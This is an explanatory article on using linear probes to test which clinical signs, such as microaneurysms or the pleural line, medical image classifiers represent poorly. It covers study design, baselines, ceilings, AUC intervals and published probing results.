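# Linear probes as a test of which clinical features a medical image classifier misses

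## What is a linear probe, and what can it ask of a medical classifier?

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, trained on the internal values of an already trained neural network to test whether some property of the input can be easily read from them. In medical imaging, the network typically outputs a diagnosis, and the property is a clinical feature, a sign that a clinician would name in the image, such as a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel of the retina) or the pleural line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung. If the probe fails, the network may represent that sign poorly, which could explain some of the cases it misses.

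Such a tool is needed because of the way these networks learn. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, from 128,175 photographs of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists had graded each photograph three to seven times for how severe the disease was. The network reached AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990 on two new sets of images. The AUC is the probability that a random image with the disease scores above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

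An ophthalmologist grades a retinal image by looking for particular lesions, such as microaneurysms, hemorrhages, and the fatty deposits known as exudates. Older software used detectors that experts had designed for each lesion. Gulshan and colleagues gave their network only the images and the grades, and training adjusted its 22 million parameters until its scores matched the grades. The closest label to a named sign was the grade for macular edema, which the graders assigned when hard exudates lay close to the center of the retina. The team thought the network had probably learned to recognize the usual lesions, but they acknowledged that it might rely on features that humans ignore or have never noticed, and that "the exact features being used are still unknown."

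### Inside a convolutional network

Their network, Inception v3, is a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels wide, across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the pixels beneath them, adds up the products and usually sets negative sums to zero. The result is called an activation. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, with higher values where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to these channels, so it responds to combinations of simple patterns, and later layers respond to larger structures.

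The grids usually shrink with depth while the number of channels grows. In ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, a color image enters as 3 channels of 224 by 224 pixels and leaves the last block of layers as 2,048 channels of 7 by 7. Pooling then reduces each grid to one number, usually its mean or maximum. These 2,048 numbers make up the penultimate layer. For each diagnosis, the output layer computes a weighted sum of them and turns it into a score.

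That last step is only a weighted sum. A sign can affect the diagnosis only through those 2,048 numbers, and training pushes all the earlier layers to arrange them so that a weighted sum is enough to produce the diagnosis.

### Where the method comes from

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They recorded the activations *h* of a chosen layer for each image and trained a separate linear classifier on them, softmax(*Wh* + *b*). Here *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a set of offsets, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes, this is logistic regression. Training the probe changes *W* and *b* but leaves the network unchanged, so Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Keeping the probe linear also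 makes the fitting problem convex, so a poor score can't be due to the search getting stuck in a bad local solution.

They tried this on two networks that sort everyday photographs into 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel to a single number, fitted a probe after every block of layers, and measured each probe's error rate on validation images.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Channels | Probe error, first to last block |
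|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 to 0.88 |
| Blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 to 0.76 |
| Blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 to 0.51 |
| Blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 to 0.31 |

The classes become more linearly separable with depth, with one small exception where the error rises from 0.76 to 0.77. Some of the overall drop in error may come from the measurement itself, since a late probe had 2,048 inputs and an early one had 256. If the raw image was pooled in the same way, its probe had three. But the error also drops among blocks with equal numbers of channels, so the number of inputs cannot explain the whole drop. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio gave every probe 1,000 activations drawn at random from its layer, and separability again rose smoothly. They admit that this was not quite fair either, because some layers have about 4,000 activations and one has 426,320.

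A good probe score does not by itself show that a network learned anything from training. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random, and the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers.

### Why later layers can score higher while holding less

Each layer computes its output from the layer before it and from nothing else, so it cannot contain more information about the image than that layer did. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality. If *c* is some fact about the case, *h*₁ the activations of one layer and *h*₂ those of the next, then

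I(*c*; *h*₂) ≤ I(*c*; *h*₁),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Probe scores that rise with depth seem to contradict this.

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion in the savannah, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would help someone who needs to escape the lion.

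A two-pixel example shows the mechanism. Each pixel is either dark (0) or bright (1), all four combinations are equally common, and there is an edge between the pixels when exactly one is bright. Any weighted sum of the two pixels has an AUC of 0.5 for detecting the edge, which is no better than chance. Suppose the next layer has two units. One outputs the first pixel minus the second, the other outputs the second minus the first, and both set negative results to zero. The sum of the two units is 1 when there is an edge and 0 when there isn't, so a linear probe on this layer has an AUC of 1.0. The layer also loses information, because two dark pixels and two bright ones now give identical activations.

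Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the idea into a definition. Choose a family V of models that an observer may use, for instance all linear ones. Find the member of V that best predicts *c* from the activations, and record its average log loss, the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Do the same for the best member that receives no activations at all. The improvement is the V-information:

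I_V(*h* → *c*) = H_V(*c*) − H_V(*c* | *h*),

where each H_V is the lowest average loss available within the family. If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. With linear models only, it is in effect what a linear probe estimates. In the two-pixel case the linear information about the edge rises from zero to one bit, while the mutual information stays at one bit throughout. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) has the more careful wording, that processing creates no new information and can only make existing information more usable.

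Linear probes make particular sense at the penultimate layer of a medical classifier, because the output layer that takes those activations as input is also linear.

### Probing for the diagnosis and probing for a sign

Alain and Bengio probed for the same classes that their networks had learned to predict. The medical equivalent is a probe for retinopathy in a network that grades retinopathy. This probe can show at what depth the diagnosis becomes readable, but it adds little at the penultimate layer, because the output layer already computes a weighted sum for that label and the probe more or less rebuilds it. It doesn't show which lesions the score depends on.

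A probe for microaneurysms in the same network can help identify clinical signs that the network lacks, which a probe for the diagnosis cannot do. Clinicians mark which images contain microaneurysms, the developers run those images through the frozen network, and the probe learns to predict the marks from the activations. The network's training did not include these marks. If the probe succeeds on new images, the activations separate eyes with microaneurysms from eyes without them. If it fails, microaneurysms may be one of the signs that the network lacks.

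Alain and Bengio had already noted that a probe can use different labels from the network's own, to test whether a given part of the model holds information about the factor those labels describe. *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions* (2021) applied this idea to retinal photographs, using networks for 93 different variables and probing each network for the other variables, which took nearly 164,000 models in all.

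In the original experiments, separability rose with depth for the classes in the training labels, which are the only classes that training pushes the last layer to separate. The same rise cannot be assumed for a clinical feature, because training does not directly push the network to separate it. If hemorrhages are enough to determine the grade in most training images, a network can discard information about microaneurysms with little loss of training accuracy, and a probe for microaneurysms might do worse at the last layer than in the middle of the network.

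### Why average accuracy cannot settle it

A high AUC does not make probing unnecessary, because a network that scores 0.99 may still have missed signs that matter. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence of this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to describe a label that groups visibly different kinds of case, so that a classifier can fail on one kind while its average performance stays high.

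Their simplest method was to have a radiologist add finer labels to the test images and then to score the existing classifier on each subgroup. A network for detecting hip fractures on pelvic X-rays had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it found only 91.1% of the cervical fractures and 90.0% of those the radiologist called subtle. Only 38 fractures were subtle, so if the network had missed all of them and caught the rest, it would still have found 94% of the total. The AUCs of the subgroups did not differ significantly, and the gap appeared only in sensitivity at the threshold the system used.

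A radiologist reviewed the errors of a public chest X-ray network on collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and noticed that the missed cases were often patients without a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. He then labeled the whole test set for drains. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Eighty percent of the cases had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on treated patients rather than on untreated ones, whose lives may depend on detection.

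Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether gaps like these could be noise, using CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in which 100 kinds of object form 20 broad classes. A network trained only on the broad classes did over 30 percentage points worse on some kinds than on their class as a whole. When the team shuffled the finer labels at random, the variance between subgroups shrank by 66% on average, so chance accounts for only part of the spread. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals and by 14 on dolphins. They note that they examined only a handful of tasks and that the size of the effect will vary with the task.

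Subgroup scores of this kind need labels that hospitals rarely keep. Records list age and sex, but not whether a fracture was subtle. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also argues that slicing test data by recorded attributes can't reveal failures linked to unrecorded ones. Where the labels exist, subgroup scores can link misses to a specific sign. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that networks were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, a pulling-together of the breast tissue, even after allowing for breast density, race and age.

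A low score on a subgroup doesn't show why a classifier does poorly there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network to separate normal from abnormal bone and joint X-rays. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the most common of the three abnormalities they labeled. The network may not have represented worn joints well. But the original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the network may have represented them well and learned from bad labels to classify them as normal. A probe for joint degeneration might distinguish between these explanations, because it uses the network's activations and bypasses the output layer.

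### The inference from a low score

People who use probes generally reason in this way. *Lost in the Hype* (2026), which studies medical multimodal language models rather than convolutional classifiers, states the assumption that probing "reveals which information is encoded" at a given depth. An experiment by Alain and Bengio provides a precedent for trusting a low score. They built a deliberately impractical network of 128 layers, with a connection that let the signal skip the first half. The network trained, and its error did not indicate a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half.

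Suppose a probe for microaneurysms on the penultimate layer has an AUC close to 0.5 on held-out images. This probe, trained with these labels, could not tell images with microaneurysms from images without them. The developers infer from this that the network does not represent microaneurysms. The low score supports this inference, but too few labeled images or a non-linear encoding could also produce it. They then infer that the output layer has no information with which to detect disease when a microaneurysm is the only sign. They can check this second inference against the classifier's errors. If it is correct, the classifier should miss eyes in which microaneurysms are the only lesion more often than eyes that also have other signs.

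## How is a probing study carried out?

In a probing study, developers use some of the labeled images to fit one probe for each clinical feature and the rest to score it. Interpreting the score takes the most care, because an AUC of 0.70 may indicate a serious gap for one feature and be close to the best achievable for another.

### Labeling the audit set

The developers list the clinical features before they see any results, usually starting with the signs clinicians use to make the diagnosis. For a collapsed lung, the list might include the pleural line, the absence of lung markings beyond that line, and a shift of the heart to one side. An expert must be able to mark each sign as present or absent from the image alone.

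Experts then mark every sign on every image in the audit set, which the developers keep separate from the classifier's training data. A network often fits its training images more closely than new ones, so its activations on the training images could make a sign look easier to read than it is in practice.

Building such an audit set takes a lot of expert time. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 3,543 chest X-rays on which three board-certified radiologists had drawn boxes around ten kinds of abnormality. Only 201 of the images contained a calcification, and only 142 contained a mass. The X-rays came from NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 images that software had originally labeled by searching the written reports.

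Machine-generated labels can make a probing study's results unreliable. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) wanted chest-drain labels for the X-rays in NIH-CXR14. They had human labels only for patients with a collapsed lung, so they used labels generated by a neural network for everyone else. When they checked five of those images themselves, they found a drain in three that the network had labeled as having none. Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, but a probe trained on labels with such errors could score poorly even if the classifier represented drains well.

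### Splitting by patient

The developers split the audit set into training and test images by patient, so that nobody appears in both. Hospitals often X-ray the same person many times, and two images of one patient show the same ribs, scars and perhaps pacemaker. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the probe can score well by matching images of the same patient instead of detecting the sign.

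Each patient's images should stay together when the data are split, including in any further splits within the training data. The official test set of NIH-CXR14, for example, has 25,596 images from 2,797 patients, or about nine per patient. Pedersen and colleagues split their data by patient identifier, and *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, a retinal study, held out 12.5% of its 68,000 patients.

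### From an image to a vector

Next, the developers freeze the network and run each audit image through it once. They use inference mode because some layers would otherwise give outputs that depend on the other images in the batch. They save the activations at each layer of interest.

Researchers usually record activations from several layers, because different features become readable at different depths. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) probed ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for two properties of everyday photographs. The network had learned to identify snakes, and probe accuracy for "contains a snake" rose through all its layers. Accuracy for an abrupt change from fine to coarse texture peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In the retinal study, which probed Inception v3, probes for a variable other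 than the one the network had learned to predict also generally did best in the middle layers, though the best layer varied between pairs of variables.

A convolutional layer produces too many activations to fit a probe reliably on a small audit set. A middle block of ResNet-50, for example, outputs 1,024 channels of 14 by 14 activations, or 200,704 activations per image. Pooling each channel into a single number reduces these to a vector *z* of 1,024 numbers, but discards where in the image each channel responded.

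### Fitting the probe

The probe is a logistic regression on this vector:

p(feature | image) = σ(*w*·*z* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Here *w* holds one weight for each pooled activation, and *w*·*z* + *b* is their weighted sum plus an offset. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The fitting procedure searches for the *w* and *b* that minimize

−Σ log p(correct label) + λ‖*w*‖²,

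where the first term adds up the log loss over the training images and ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The second term is called an L2 penalty, and λ sets its strength. A larger λ forces the probe to use smaller weights.

The penalty matters because a probe on the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights but may have only a few hundred training images. With more weights than images, a linear model can usually fit any set of labels, including random ones. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), probes without a penalty classified every training image correctly for all 148 concepts tested. Once a probe does this, doubling its weights makes all the probabilities more extreme and lowers the loss further, so there is no best set of weights and they grow without limit.

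Cross-validation is a way to choose the penalty strength, λ, without using the test patients. Muthyala and colleagues divided their training images into five parts, fitted the probe on four of them, and measured its AUC on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been used once for validation. They did this for four values of λ, chose the one with the best average AUC, refitted the probe on all the training images, and ran it once on the test set. They also rescaled every activation to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, using means and standard deviations calculated from the training images only. Without this step, the penalty would most affect activations with a small numerical range.

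The developers report the AUC on the test patients with a 95% interval, because accuracy would be misleading for a rare sign. If 15 of 600 images show the sign, a probe that always predicts that the sign is absent has an accuracy of 97.5% but an AUC of 0.5.

Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate a confidence interval for the AUC. They resample the test set with replacement about a thousand times and measure how much the AUC varies. They should resample patients rather than images. *A 344 KB linear probe on frozen features*, a self-published description of a probe on a large multimodal model (not a convolutional network), reports that resampling images made the intervals about 1.5 times too narrow on the NIH-CXR14 test set.

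The interval does not account for chance in how the patients were split. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, compared pretrained transformer networks for brain MRI with an untrained copy. He probed for age, sex and autism diagnosis at five depths, which made 30 comparisons. On a single split, the pretrained network scored at least 0.05 higher in five of them. When he averaged over 50 random splits, it scored that much higher in one. Repeating the split takes little extra computation, because the developers need to compute the activations only once.

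### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

When a study records several layers, reporting only the highest test AUC tends to overstate how well a probe can detect the feature. Each layer's test AUC is its true AUC plus sampling error, and the highest is likely to be one whose error was positive. Suppose none of the five layers a study records encodes a feature, and 15 of 600 test images contain that feature. Each AUC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five would average about 0.59. The real inflation is usually smaller, because errors tend to be correlated across layers of the same network.

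*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports AUCs for probes on language models that answered medical questions. With the training labels shuffled, so that the probes had nothing to learn, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but the best-layer values averaged about 0.56, and one reached 0.622.

In a study of a classifier's weaknesses, this inflation hides gaps by making a missing feature seem weakly present. The developers can avoid it by choosing both the layer and the penalty inside cross-validation, or by naming the layer in advance. The penultimate layer is the natural choice if they want to know what information the output layer receives. They can still publish the other layers' scores, as long as they publish all of them.

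### Floors

A probe can score an AUC above 0.5 for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Developers therefore repeat the measurement under conditions where the network's training cannot have helped, and use the results as baselines.

The simplest baseline comes from shuffling the feature labels among the training patients and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty and layer. The resulting AUC should be close to 0.5. If it is consistently higher, the procedure itself is inflating the scores. One shuffle isn't enough, because the weights of a probe fitted to random labels may happen to line up with a real difference between patients. In *A 344 KB linear probe on frozen features*, the shuffled AUCs averaged 0.5002 over 14 findings but ranged from 0.434 for emphysema to 0.535 for an enlarged heart. Averaging many shuffles removes most of this variation.

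An untrained network of the same architecture gives a more demanding baseline. Its random filters still respond to brightness, edges and texture, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, identified shapes and textures with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

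Rahbar's study of brain scans shows how misleading a probe's score can be without a baseline. He probed for the hospital where each scan was made and scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.948 on the network pretrained on brain scans, 0.956 on an untrained copy, and 0.95 on the raw scan shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points. The differences between hospitals were already detectable in the raw scans, so the pretrained network's high score is not evidence that pretraining taught it to recognize scanners.

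Probes can also score higher on an untrained network than on a trained one. In Rahbar's 30 comparisons for age, sex and diagnosis, the untrained copy led by at least 0.05 in nine. These scores were low and noisy, so he drew no conclusion about what pretraining destroys. But if a probe scores clearly lower on a trained classifier than on its untrained copy, training has probably made the feature harder for the probe to read.

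Metadata provide a third floor. The developers fit the same kind of model to the patient's age and sex, the scanner and the view, without the image. *A 344 KB linear probe on frozen features* used only the view position, which records the direction of the X-ray beam and often indicates whether the patient was well enough to stand. For edema, fluid in the lungs, the view position alone gave an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.82 for the probe on the image. A probe that does no better than the metadata may be detecting a confounder. If a metadata score falls below 0.5, the developers should subtract it from 1, which is the score they would get by reversing the model's predictions. For hernia, the raw score of 0.34 became a floor of 0.66.

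### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang warned in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a probe is itself a trained model and, if flexible enough, can learn a task from activations that merely identify the input. They therefore compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers, because a craftsperson's results depend on skill as well as on the material.

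Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes that identified each word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "dog" might be labeled a verb everywhere it occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn this task only by memorizing the label of each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

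| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorize nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to keep probes linear, even though a nonlinear probe might find features that a linear one misses. The linear probe still memorized a lot, but Hewitt and Liang found that a suitable penalty or fewer training examples could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on some tasks.

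Shuffled labels can't detect this problem because they have no pattern that carries over to new patients, so even a very flexible probe scores about 0.5 on the test set. A control task needs something that recurs in both training and test data, as words do. Patients don't recur after a patient-level split, but scanners, hospitals and views do. For X-rays, developers could assign one random label to each combination of scanner, hospital and view, then measure how well the probe learns those labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to language models by assigning one random label to each position in a chain of reasoning. Its control probes used the same penalty as the real ones, and selectivity was the real AUC minus the control AUC.

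Selectivity also affects comparisons between networks and layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer, but it was more selective, at 31.4. On an untrained version of the network, the probe was almost as accurate, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang think that the probe on the untrained network was relying more on the identity of the words and less on anything that reflected grammar. A trained network may therefore have learned something even if a probe is no more accurate on it than on an untrained version.

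*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, but they rest on Hewitt and Liang's questionable assumption that only the probe can have learned the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this assumption, after a probing method that looked selective by other tests scored 74% on a control task. Even when labels are random, the network may hold information that helps predict them. In the X-ray version, a high control score could mean that the probe is too flexible or that the network represents the scanner very clearly.

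### Ceilings

A low probe score can be attributed to the network only if a higher score was possible. To check this, researchers usually train a second network directly on the feature, with all its layers free to change, and test it on the same patients. If this network detects the pleural line with an AUC of 0.91, the images and labels contain enough information to reach that score.

The ceiling, or the best score the images allow, should be estimated with a neural network trained on the task, because a simple model of the pixels can miss a sign that is present. Muthyala and colleagues blurred a square of 8 by 8 pixels in half of their X-rays and tested whether various models could pick out the altered images. A linear model had an AUC of 0.498, about chance, even when it received only the small window around the blur. ResNet-50, trained on the task, reached 0.983. With a square of 4 by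 4 pixels, ResNet-50 reached only 0.685, so a probe that scored 0.65 on those images would have been close to the ceiling.

A second network trained on the feature can underestimate the upper limit, because it may train badly or have too few examples. On NIH-CXR14, *A 344 KB linear probe on frozen features* reports a mean AUC of 0.759 for the probe, against 0.745 for a convolutional network that the creators of the dataset had trained from end to end. When a probe scores higher than the second network, that network's score is too low to serve as the upper limit. Developers with a small audit set may need to train the second network on a larger collection.

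Disagreement between experts also limits how well a probe can score. If two radiologists often disagree about whether a sign is present, a model can match one radiologist's labels perfectly only by copying that person's habits. The developers can score the second radiologist against the first one's labels, as they do the probe. For yes-or-no labels, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a second radiologist who finds the sign in 70% of the images where the first did, and rules it out in 90% of the others, has an AUC of 0.80.

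Asking the second expert for a graded rating gives a fairer ceiling than asking for yes-or-no marks, which tend to understate what the expert can do. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) analyzed one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal." They got an AUC of 0.893 directly from the ratings and 0.911 from a fitted smooth curve. The direct figure was lower because even five grades leave many ties.

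### How rarity widens the interval

Hanley and McNeil also derived a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which developers can use before they collect any labels. Let θ be the AUC they expect, *n*₊ the number of test images with the feature and *n*₋ the number without it. Then

SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (*n*₊ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (*n*₋ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (*n*₊*n*₋)}.

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Both depend on the distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that its shape made little difference and recommended the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

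For an AUC of 0.70, Q₁ is 0.538 and Q₂ is 0.576. If 60 of 600 test images contain the feature, the standard error is 0.039 and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about ±0.08. If only 15 contain it, the standard error is 0.077 and the interval is about ±0.15, or 0.55 to 0.85, which is too wide to distinguish a probe that barely works from one that works well.

Adding images without the feature hardly narrows the interval. As *n*₋ grows, the standard error approaches √[(Q₂ − θ²)/*n*₊], which is 0.076 for 15 positives, so even a million normal X-rays would leave the interval at about ±0.15. To halve it, the developers need four times as many positives. If the sign is rare, they may have to search the hospital's archive for more examples.

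The formula assumes that the images are independent. *A 344 KB linear probe on frozen features* had 86 test images with a hernia and an AUC of 0.78, for which the formula gives an interval of about ±0.06, while resampling patients gave about ±0.09. The formula's symmetric interval is also inaccurate when the AUC is close to 1, because the true uncertainty extends further down than up. No method gives a useful interval with very few positives, such as the four test images with a collapsed lung from one scanner in the study by Pedersen and colleagues.

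### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. A hospital wants to know whether its chest X-ray classifier represents five signs. Radiologists label an audit set, and the developers set aside 600 test images from 600 different patients. They decide in advance to probe the penultimate layer. The floor in the table is the highest of the three floors, and the ceiling is the score of a network trained directly on the sign. The intervals come from Hanley and McNeil's formula.

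| Sign (invented data) | Positives | Floor AUC | Probe AUC (95% interval) | Ceiling AUC | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 180 | 0.66 | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 0.93 | Well represented |
| Pleural line | 60 | 0.58 | 0.70 (0.62–0.78) | 0.91 | Weakly represented |
| Rib fracture | 15 | 0.56 | 0.70 (0.55–0.85) | 0.83 | Undecided |
| Overinflated lungs | 120 | 0.82 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.86 | Readable, but training may have added nothing |
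| Faint net-like scarring | 90 | 0.55 | 0.64 (0.57–0.71) | 0.67 | Low, but so is the ceiling |

The fluid probe's score is far above its floor, and the score's interval includes the ceiling, so the classifier's activations hold nearly all the information about fluid that a dedicated network could find.

The pleural line and the rib fracture have the same probe AUC, but the interval for the pleural line is entirely far below the ceiling, while the interval for the fracture includes both the floor and the ceiling. The classifier might therefore represent fractures as well as possible or not at all, and the developers should find more examples of fractures before drawing a conclusion about them.

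The high probe score for overinflated lungs is no evidence that the classifier learned this sign, because a probe on an untrained network reaches 0.82. Overinflated lungs darken much of the image, which random filters can detect. The classifier's output layer could still use this information.

The probe scores lowest on faint scarring, but the dedicated network does hardly better, and a second radiologist's marks on the same images had an AUC of only 0.69 against the first radiologist's. Either the sign is barely visible at this resolution or the experts don't agree on what it is. The developers can't attribute the low score to the classifier until they have better labels or sharper images.

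The ceiling is also an estimate, with an interval of about ±0.05 for the pleural line, so the developers should test the gap of 0.21 directly. Treating the two AUCs as independent gives the gap an interval of ±0.09. But both models were tested on the same patients, and an image that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), uses this correlation to reduce the error of the difference. With a correlation of 0.4 between the two AUCs, the interval shrinks to ±0.07. For the fracture, the interval is still ±0.15 around a gap of 0.13, so the gap could be positive or negative.

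Testing many signs also produces false alarms. Even if all five probes matched their ceilings, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one interval fell entirely below its ceiling. Muthyala and colleagues made many more comparisons and adjusted their significance tests for this.

A very large test set can show that a probe scoring 0.90 is reliably below a ceiling of 0.92, even though that gap may not matter to any patient. The developers should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap they care about. A sign counts as weakly represented when its probe scores below the ceiling by at least that margin and the interval around the score excludes the ceiling.

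## Which clinical features have probes found weakly represented?

Published probing studies report some of their lowest scores for the elongation of cell nuclei in a breast cancer classifier and for two voltage-dependent findings in an ECG transformer. The networks may represent these features weakly, but the studies did not compare the scores with the highest that the input and labels allow, so the input or labels could explain the low scores instead.

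Low scores are easy to miss in this literature because researchers usually run probes as a preliminary step in testing whether a network relies on the signs that clinicians use. They fit a probe for a feature, take the probe's direction in activation space (the concept activation vector), and measure how the diagnosis changes when the activations move in that direction. If the probe scores poorly, its direction means little, so they leave the feature out of the rest of the analysis. Someone looking for a classifier's weaknesses would most want to know about these omitted features.

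### Features that researchers dropped

In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) examined a ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, that separated tumor from normal tissue in microscope images from breast cancer patients with 92% accuracy. They chose six measurements to reflect what pathologists consider when they grade a tumor. Three described the nuclei: area, eccentricity (how elongated they are) and Euler number (the number of separate objects minus the number of holes in them). The other three described texture. The team calculated the measurements from 300 small images of breast tissue in which people had outlined every nucleus by hand.

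The measurements are continuous, so Graziani and colleagues used linear regression instead of logistic regression and scored it by

R² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the measured value, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than always predicting the average has an R² of 0.

Eccentricity and Euler number had low R² values on validation data, with wide confidence intervals over repeated runs. The team dropped both and concluded that they were "not appropriate to the task." Alternatively, the network may represent the shape of nuclei poorly and would do better if it represented it well, since pathologists grade how much nuclei vary in shape as well as size. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody trained a second network on eccentricity to see what score was possible, and the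 wide intervals suggest that 300 images may have been too few.

It is also unclear how much the result reflects training on tumor images. The network had first learned to classify everyday photographs, and Graziani and colleagues describe using the tumor images to fine-tune its decision layer. If the earlier layers did not change, the low scores are for features the network learned from the everyday photographs.

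The four measurements they kept show how much a score can depend on pooling. For the area of the nuclei, the R² values were:

| Pooling | First layer | Start of third stage | Start of fourth stage | Start of last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Maximum | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

At the start of the third stage, the same network appears to represent nucleus area moderately well or not at all, depending on how the researchers summarize each channel. Small samples also inflate some of these values. Adjusting for fitting 64 activations to 300 images lowered the first layer's R² for texture contrast from 0.24 to 0.04.

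Graziani and colleagues also probed an Inception V1 network that grades retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal blood vessels in babies born early. They used six measures of how wide, curved and winding the vessels were. At the last layer they probed, the mean of an index of winding had the lowest R², 0.56. The median of the same index reached 0.72 with mean pooling. A few very winding vessels can shift the mean without moving the median, so the difference may come from how the researchers summarized the vessels.

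All of these retinal scores may be too high. The team took the probe images from the network's own training set and used only normal eyes and the most severe cases. Winding vessels help define the severe grade, so a probe could score well just by telling the two groups apart.

In dermatology, the low scores came mostly from a small dataset. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020) probed an Inception v4 network from the RECOD lab at the University of Campinas. The network sorts skin lesions into moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. Using images from two public collections, they probed one intermediate layer for patterns that dermatologists look for, including a grid of pigmented lines, streaks at the edge, a blue-whitish veil, and regression structures, which are pale or gray-blue patches.

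| Sign | Positives in derm7pt (823 images) | Positives in PH2 (200 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 333 | 30 |
| Regression structures | 233 | 25 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 182 | 36 |

On derm7pt, every probe was clearly more accurate than probes trained on random labels. On PH2, many probes were close to that baseline, and the team excluded signs whose probes were less than 55% accurate from its later analysis. The team discusses the low-scoring signs only as a group and attributes their scores to the small number of positive examples.

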